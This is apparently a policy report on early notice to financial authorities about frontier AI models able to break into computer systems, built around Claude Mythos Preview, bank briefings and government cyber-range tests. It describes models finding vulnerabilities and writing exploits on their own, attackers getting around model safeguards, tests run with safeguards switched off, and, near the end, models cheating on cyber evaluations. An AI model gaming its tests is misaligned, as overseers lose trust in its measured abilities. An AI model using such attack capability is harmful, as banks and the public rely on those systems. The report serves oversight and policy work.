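# Early notice to governments of new AI models that could threaten financial stability

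## Why financial authorities want early notice of new AI models

Early notice is information that an AI developer gives a public authority about a model before releasing it. Central banks, finance ministries and financial supervisors began to take the subject seriously in 2026, when the newest models became good enough at breaking into computer systems to make them worry about banks. The issue became urgent with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release.

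These authorities protect financial stability, which is the ability of the financial system as a whole to keep making payments, lending and settling trades under stress. One bank can lose money or data without threatening it. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described a stable system as one that absorbs shocks and does not amplify them. The committee listed four ways in which AI might threaten that stability: its use in lending and insurance decisions, its use in trading, reliance on a few AI suppliers, and better-equipped cyber attackers. A year later, cyber attackers were the Bank's most immediate concern about frontier models.

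### Notice, access and approval

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. It gives the central bank early notice if, on 1 May, it shares the release date and reports that the model broke into simulated company networks in the developer's own tests. The central bank must then rely on the developer's account. If the developer also lets a government laboratory run the model and try the attacks during May, the central bank has pre-release access. The developer may still release the model on 1 June, whatever the laboratory finds. The central bank could prevent this only if it had approval, a legal power to forbid or delay a release.

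Kutler and Weldon report in *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all agreed to submit models for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, which gives the government a form of access. In June 2026 the US government went much further and issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both off for every customer, and it began restoring access on 1 July, after the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls. The directive was still not quite a form of approval, because customers were already using the models when it arrived.

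### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

The trouble would start in software that banks share with everybody else: operating systems, web browsers, cloud services, and the free open-source components on which other programs depend. A flaw that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability, and the update that repairs it is called a patch. Frontier models find vulnerabilities in large numbers. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026, and had disclosed 1,596 to the maintainers of 281 projects. A candidate can turn out to be a false alarm, so somebody has to check it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, around twenty times its normal rate. Defenders ran these searches, but an attacker with the same model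 could run the same search and keep the results secret.

Once a vulnerability is discovered, defenders must fix it before attackers exploit it. A bank has to confirm that the vulnerability is real, judge how serious it is, work out which of its systems contain the faulty code, and then obtain, test and install a fix without taking down a live service. Old systems and outside suppliers slow this work, and an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers who get into a network now take 29 minutes on average to start moving to other machines inside it, 65% less than a year earlier. The average covers attackers in general, so AI may explain only part of the fall.

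Developers try to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals by limiting who can use a model or building in safeguards. The Bank of England expects such barriers to delay misuse more than prevent it. Attackers can use prompts to get around a model's safeguards, take over a trusted customer's account or steal the model itself. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

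If one bank stops operating, the others can usually carry on. The financial system is in danger when many stop at once, and Adrian and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Many institutions may run the same flawed component, so that a single method of attack works on all of them within days. Or they may depend on the same supplier, such as a large cloud company, whose failure stops them all even though nobody has attacked their own systems. Ordinary technical faults have already caused milder disruption of this kind. Adrian and colleagues cite the February 2025 outage of TARGET, which settles payments between banks in the euro area, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system. Both showed that an operational failure can spread to core markets.

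Loss of confidence spreads the damage further. When a bank cannot send payments, the firms waiting for the money run short too. Depositors and lenders who cannot tell which banks have been attacked have a reason to pull their money out of all of them. A bank that loses its funding this way must sell assets quickly. Such a fire sale pushes prices down, which causes losses for everyone else who holds the same assets, including banks that were not attacked. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), a blog post from May, includes funding strains, doubts about solvency and fire sales in its account of an extreme cyber incident.

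The Bank of England also describes how AI models could disrupt financial services without an attack. If models find vulnerabilities much faster than before, banks and suppliers have to patch them much faster too, and a rushed or badly tested patch can itself bring down a service. The Bank expects this to happen more often however the technology develops.

Early notice helps banks and their suppliers fix flaws before attackers exploit them, though it does not make the model any weaker. A warning some weeks before release gives them time to clear their backlog of known flaws, put more people on patching and rehearse working without a key supplier before attackers have access to the model.

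### When the announcement itself moves markets

A new model can also unsettle markets without being used in an attack. Investors hear what it can do, decide that some company's business is worth less than they thought, and sell the company's shares or debt. This happened several times in early 2026.

The biggest episode came after Anthropic released legal, financial and marketing plug-ins for its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, on Friday 30 January. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, as Zahn reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% that day. By Wednesday it had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about $830 billion in value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Debt prices also fell. More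 than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies dropped to distressed prices in four weeks, as Ford and Reinicke reported in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (2026).

The release of Anthropic's plug-ins seems to have sped up a fall that was already under way. The slide had lasted six sessions by Wednesday 4 February, so it began on 28 January, two days before the release, and the loans had been falling for even longer. The Star's *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) lists the launch as one of several triggers; the German software company SAP, for example, had disappointed investors with a revenue forecast the week before.

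Cybersecurity shares fell in late February after Anthropic unveiled a tool that scans code for flaws. CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10%, and Netskope and Tenable 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Shares fell again on 27 March, when details of the unannounced Mythos model leaked. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler lost more than 5% and Tenable 8.3%, ShareCompare (2026) reported that afternoon. Anthropic had confirmed nothing, and analysts at the bank Berenberg thought the functions under discussion were not new in principle. If a rumour about a model can move share prices this much, the contents of a confidential notice to a regulator could too, and anyone who saw the notice early could trade on it.

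These falls hurt shareholders but did not destabilise the financial system. A drop in share prices threatens financial stability mainly when investors have bought with borrowed money and must sell to repay it, or when the companies themselves are heavily in debt. Both kinds of borrowing grew during 2026. In July the Bank of England reported a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing in equity markets. In November it estimated that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With so much money invested in AI, a disappointing model could do as much damage as an impressive one. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that investor sentiment could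 change if news about the adoption of AI fell short of hopes, and that markets were vulnerable to such a change.

Even so, the authorities care about when a model is released almost entirely because of cyber risk. The Bank of England deals with market risk by monitoring valuations, borrowing and debt, and early notice of a launch would not change any of these.

### How large the risk is, and how likely

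In its July report, the Bank of England judged that the risk of a system-wide cyber event had risen significantly since December 2025, and it set out three scenarios. Neither that report nor the IMF staff note gives a probability for such an event or an overall estimate of its cost.

In the best of the Bank's three scenarios, defenders use frontier models well enough to keep the backlog of unrepaired flaws stable, but they have to patch constantly and come to depend on a handful of AI companies. In the middle scenario, the large banks cope, but disruption at a smaller shared supplier, or at a telecoms or energy company, spreads to many firms at once. In the worst, models improve quickly, attackers get hold of them quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog grows, and an attack that interrupts payments, trading and settlement together becomes more likely. The Bank did not say which scenario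 it expects.

The Bank's best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. Recent models completed both of AISI's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, and no earlier model had managed either. Nobody was defending those networks, and the Bank added that such a result does not show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended target, as a large bank should be. It also advised firms not to assume this limit would last, because models had already overcome several others faster than experts expected.

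Industry surveys measure how worried people are rather than how likely an attack is. In the first half of 2026, before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents to the Bank's survey named cyber-attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% put it first. In later research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier models to have a moderate or high impact on their own risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The article also reports that the Bank will add such models to a 2027 resilience test.

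In May, the IMF's staff said the danger was limited because few people had access to the strongest models and because the specialised, closed software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code. They expected both protections to weaken quickly. In the longer June note, Adrian and colleagues added that the governance of frontier AI "remains largely voluntary and developer-led", so authorities depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives some reason for pessimism. It finds that frontier models strengthen both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers.

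In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said cyber and operational risks were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cited more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models, and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents. It also reported that the UK financial system had stayed resilient through a year of market swings.

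### The sceptical view

Banks have defended against hackers for decades, and some specialists think the new models pose no new kind of risk. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, concluded from the July report that the underlying risks are not new but that firms have less time to manage them. Mark McCreary, who heads AI and information security at the law firm Fox Rothschild, told Kutler and Weldon that "we are accelerating into a threat era that was already forming", and that the fundamentals of good security had not changed. Thomas Vartanian, of the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, warned that any new product attracts hype, although he thought Mythos was much more than clever marketing.

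The authorities mostly agree with this. The Bank of England wrote in July that the issue was a change in the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and Adrian and colleagues also attribute the danger to scale rather than new techniques. The argument does not depend on Mythos being exceptional. The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) observes that even a model no better than its rivals would be another step in the steady improvement of the tools available to criminals.

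The sceptics have a point about how much early notice is worth. If attacks get faster with every generation of models, a warning about one model helps only until the next one arrives, and permanently faster patching may be the better investment. IMF staff made a similar point about holding models back, which they thought unlikely to replace durable defences. A few weeks' warning is still useful to a bank that can patch quickly, but it does little for one that needs months to install a fix.

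### The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 28 August 2026 he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies, ahead of their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He told them that cyber risk was the most immediate concern that frontier models raised for the financial system. He also warned that many jurisdictions lack sufficient protocols, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). Seers, reporting for Reuters, wrote that many countries have no systems in place to manage the deployment of advanced models.

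In a letter, Bailey urged governments to prioritize steps that would help developers release their models safely, according to the FSB (2026). The request is unusual because the FSB's members supervise banks and markets, not software developers. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets it as a call to shift safety controls to developers and to the period before release. The FSB's announcement of the letter does not say whether the steps should include notice, access or approval. The FSB promised only to consider what it could do within its own mandate.

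Bailey took the matter to the G20 on the grounds that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). Banks in every country run much the same software. A government with good protocols can therefore still be unprepared for a model from abroad unless the developer or the developer's home government warns it in time.

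## Who was told about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and when

In April 2026 the United States had no set procedure for warning financial authorities about a new AI model. Anthropic decided whom to tell about Mythos Preview and what to tell them, and the officials who heard about it decided whom to warn next. Some companies had been using the model for weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, while the Federal Reserve was still asking for access in mid-July.

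### What Anthropic found in testing

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of the model on 24 February. Over the following weeks, they used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the makers of widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, describes three cases. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its tight security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

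Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview found far more and could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. In one test, it reproduced a known vulnerability and built an exploit on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

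None of the published examples came from a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that let a hacker's website read data from another site the victim had open. Anthropic's security team gave the victim's bank as an example.

In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it would not make the model generally available because of this large increase in capability. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had first tried the model with a small group and that "the feedback was overwhelmingly clear". Graham expected other developers to have similar models within six to eighteen months, so holding this one back would do little more than give defenders a head start.

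Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports a different account from Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser. He told Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with officials but no such agreement. If Hassett was right, the government obtained through persuasion roughly what a legal power to approve the model's release would have given it. But he may have been taking some credit for a decision the company had already made.

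### The weeks before the announcement

The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that someone at Anthropic misconfigured the system that manages its website, exposing a blog post that predicted a wave of models able to exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. According to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*, news of the leak broke on 26 March and forced Anthropic to confirm it was testing the model, and cybersecurity shares fell the next day.

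Senior American officials knew about the model by around the end of March. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of the main AI and security companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that they asked how secure the models were and how to respond to cyber attacks. Vance had become worried after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. Bessent therefore probably knew about the model a week before he warned the banks.

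Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks. A company official confirmed this to Axios on 7 April but would not say whether the Pentagon had been told. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, confirmed to The Verge that the company had briefed "senior officials", but the company declined to name them. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had approached senior officials and important companies on its own initiative before the release, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

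All these accounts describe briefings or discussions, and none mentions a written notice. CISA did not get the model, but the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, did. CAISI was reportedly running its own tests by 21 April, though it may have started only after the announcement.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests that AISI ran itself, and Fortune (2026) quoted the results on 17 April. AISI must therefore have had the model by the middle of the month, and may well have had it before the announcement. This gave one part of the British government first-hand knowledge of the model when most finance ministries had only press reports.

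### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations, its "trusted partners", restricted access to the model ahead of any wider release so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic named eleven of them on 7 April. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

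The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In return, it expected partners to share what they learned where they could. It also promised to publish a report within 90 days on the flaws fixed and the lessons learned.

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners. Other banks may have been among the unnamed partners, since heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reported that American banks were testing the model that same week. Banks outside the programme benefited indirectly. A bank that runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, uses Cisco's network equipment and has Linux on its servers gains when those suppliers find and patch their own flaws, but it gets no such benefit for software it wrote itself or products from suppliers outside the programme.

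Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. It also announces that about 150 organisations are being added. In October the company made the programme part of a broader scheme that lets qualified security professionals apply for different levels of access.

### The meeting at the Treasury

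On the day of the announcement, Tuesday 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting. Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days later. Five chief executives attended: Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Jane Fraser of Citigroup, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come, but his absence mattered less because his bank already had the model.

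Most of the bankers were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest banks. They were at a dinner early in the week when they were called to the Treasury, according to a CNBC report excerpted by OODA Loop.

Reports disagree about where the meeting was held and who else attended. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* places it at the White House and says Anthropic executives took part. Bloomberg and one of CNBC's sources place it at Treasury headquarters, and Hassett said on television that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", so it was probably held there. Only American Banker reports that Anthropic took part, so that detail is doubtful. The date is better supported, because CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* has its own sources for the Tuesday and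 for Dimon's absence.

Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over how its technology could be used, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court.

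Little else about the conversation is public. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticizes the meeting for producing "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The last point is slightly overstated, because on 10 April, after the story was out, a Treasury spokesperson told PYMNTS by email that Bessent had called the meeting to start a coordinated approach to AI and that the Treasury planned more such meetings. As PYMNTS reports it, the statement did not describe what the bankers heard.

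Shah argues that the lack of a record leaves the banks legally exposed if they are later attacked. The lack of a record also made the warning harder to pass on, because after a private conversation a chief executive has to brief the bank's security staff from memory, and a bank that was not invited has nothing to read. Shah wants regulators to set out in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend. Shah also wants them to send participants a confidential written summary that goes to each bank's risk committee.

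The warning to the five banks came on the same day as the restricted release of Mythos Preview, so it gave them no advance notice of that release. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for a much wider group of customers, about two months later, in June. The banks could use those two months to patch, but nobody had promised them that time, and they could not have known in April how long they had.

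### Foreign authorities

Authorities outside the United States mostly reacted to the news. In Canada, the finance ministry, the central bank and bank executives met on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson said the new Anthropic model was one of the topics. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting with the heads of banks and insurers.

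The following week, Mythos dominated discussions among finance ministers and central bankers at the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, the main international body for financial stability, calling it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Ten days after the announcement, Bailey said regulators still had to evaluate the threat and would need to do so quickly.

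On 17 April a European Commission spokesman said that Anthropic had been in talks with the European Union about its models, including some not yet released in Europe. These talks did not amount to access. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have the technology, to avoid distorting competition. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he objected to keeping it for a select group of big American companies. His complaint was partly commercial, because a bank that can search its own code with the best available model has an advantage over one that cannot. The June expansion partly addressed this complaint by adding members from 15 countries.

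### American agencies without the model

A week after the meeting, Bessent's own department, the Treasury, was still trying to get access to the model so that it could look for vulnerabilities, Semafor reported. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was by then discussing how to use Mythos inside the government, even though officials were still trying to blacklist Anthropic. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the conversation and that sources expected a deal on access soon.

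Agencies did not get access in any obvious order of need. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic espionage, was using the model by 21 April, even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA, whose job includes helping banks and power plants protect themselves, did not have access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff over the previous year, but it is unclear whether that slowed its efforts to get the model.

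CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until June. Even then, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had not set clear terms for how the agency should use it, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Bessent had complained privately for weeks that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure.

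Congress was told later than most of the executive branch. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the new models in late April, one of the first such briefings for lawmakers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In a 3 June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren told Bessent that he had "merely convened a meeting" with the heads of big banks and had asked Anthropic for access. She wanted stronger supervision of banks' cyber defences and accused the administration of weakening it.

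Smaller banks were not at the Treasury meeting, and no report describes a separate warning to them in April. Unless a supervisor or a supplier contacted them privately, they learned about the model from Anthropic's public announcement and about the government's alarm from Bloomberg.

### The Federal Reserve

Powell knew enough about Mythos by 7 April to warn the country's biggest banks about it. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the Fed did not have the model then and went without it for at least three months. On 15 July Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that he had been asking for access to Mythos and other new models for the Fed and "other institutions". "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. When the story ran a week later, CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had obtained the model.

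An earlier report seems to conflict with Warsh's testimony about the Fed's access to Mythos. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. The pause was meant to give the banks time to strengthen their systems while "both regulators and banks test the new technology". Both accounts can be true if the Fed was testing other recent models, or if only the OCC had Mythos. Warsh's testimony is the better evidence on the Fed, because he gave it on the record and had no reason to understate the Fed's access.

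The delay matters because the Fed, besides supervising banks, runs systems through which American banks pay one another, and a flaw in those systems could stop payments at many banks at once. Financial institutions' warnings about the Fed's payment systems helped draw Bessent into AI policy in the first place, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Yet the Fed could not search these systems with the model that had caused the alarm, while JPMorgan Chase could search its own. The Fed had other tools and other models, and no report suggests that anyone attacked it in those months.

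### Missing rules and deliberate choices

The table gives the latest date by which each recipient is known to have had something where the exact date is not public.

| Recipient | Date | What it received | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | Several weeks before 7 April | Access | Anthropic |
| Vance and Bessent | About a week before 7 April | A call about AI security; Vance also had a White House briefing | White House and company heads |
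| CISA | By 7 April; June | Briefing; full access | Anthropic |
| Commerce Department and CAISI | By 7 April; by 21 April | Briefing; access for testing | Anthropic |
| JPMorgan Chase | By 7 April | Access | Project Glasswing |
| Heads of five other large banks | 7 April | Spoken warning | Treasury and Federal Reserve |
| Smaller banks and most foreign authorities | 7 April | Public announcement | Anthropic and the press |
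| AISI | By 17 April | Access for testing | Anthropic |
| NSA | By 21 April | Access | Not public |
| House committee staff | By 28 April | Briefing | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | Access | Project Glasswing |
| Federal Reserve | By 7 April; still waiting on 15 July | Knowledge of the risk, without access | Not public |

Foreign finance ministries and smaller banks had to rely on the news because no procedure made anyone responsible for telling them, so leaving them out didn't require a decision. The record of the Treasury meeting is missing for the same reason. A short standing procedure could have fixed both problems with little effort, by including a list of contacts and a written summary that officials could send to those contacts on the day.

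Other gaps came from decisions about whom to include. Anthropic picked its partners, and Bessent and Powell picked the banks they invited. The White House also held back access by opposing Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and limited computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The security concern was reasonable, since every additional user is another account that an attacker might take over. A duty to notify more people would not have settled whether to expand access, because a bank can receive a warning without receiving the model.

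Warsh's remark suggests that someone else in the government had a say over the Fed's access to the model and had not yet granted it, which would make the delay a choice. But no rule set a deadline or entitled the Fed to access, so the delay could last for months without anyone having to defend it.

Access that depends on goodwill can also stop. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. The institute had tested Mythos Preview five months earlier.

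## How a model is judged to need a notice

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself that officials needed to hear about Mythos Preview. A procedure that does not depend on one company's judgement needs a threshold, meaning a level of computing power, capability or revenue above which a duty or procedure applies. The European Union and California base theirs mainly on computing power. The US government uses a secret test of hacking ability, and the big developers have their own thresholds. All of these can cover models that pose no danger to banks and miss models that do.

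### Computing power

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six for each parameter and token.

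For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The EU's AI Act would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, although the developer could contest this. California's law, SB 53, would not count it as a frontier model unless the developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens or more. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices the state had to make.

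A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training begins, so it could notify an authority months before anybody can test the model. But computing power has no particular connection with hacking, and an efficient design can stay below a threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold.

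The formula also leaves out what users do with a model after training. A model can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, trying things and correcting its mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect in hacking tasks, with each task's length defined as the time a human expert would need. When AISI let the best models use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability grew from roughly 2 hours to 14.

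This extra computing is tiny compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 400-billion-parameter model would need 8 × 10^19 operations to work through 100 million tokens. Training it took 450,000 times as many. Better tools, such as software that lets the model run programs and keep notes, can also make it more capable without changing the training figure.

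### Tests of hacking ability

Testing the model directly avoids these problems, but it can't be done until there is a model to test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more detail about such tests than any other government body. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They range from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for an expert with ten years' experience. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

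Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack needs many in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and needs 32 steps to reach full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

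AISI has since built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of tests run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

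| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
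| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |

A notice tied to a model's release may not cover later improvements to that model. Anthropic gave AISI a second, newer version of Mythos Preview, and it solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first. A notice based on the first test would have been out of date within weeks, and no new product would have prompted another.

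The result also depends on how long the tester lets the model run. None of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that Mythos Preview could not finish it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on AISI's first two ranges, found that performance kept rising with the computing budget. A capability threshold therefore has to specify a budget as well as a score, and an authority should ask for both.

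A test can also no longer show which of two models is more dangerous, or by how much, once both score close to 100%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks every time, and that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

A high score can also overstate the danger. The first two ranges had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is more realistic, but a different set of tests suggests that the newest models have not improved at everything needed to rob a bank. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk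 to real systems but did not see it break into fully hardened ones. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a success does not always show that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure.

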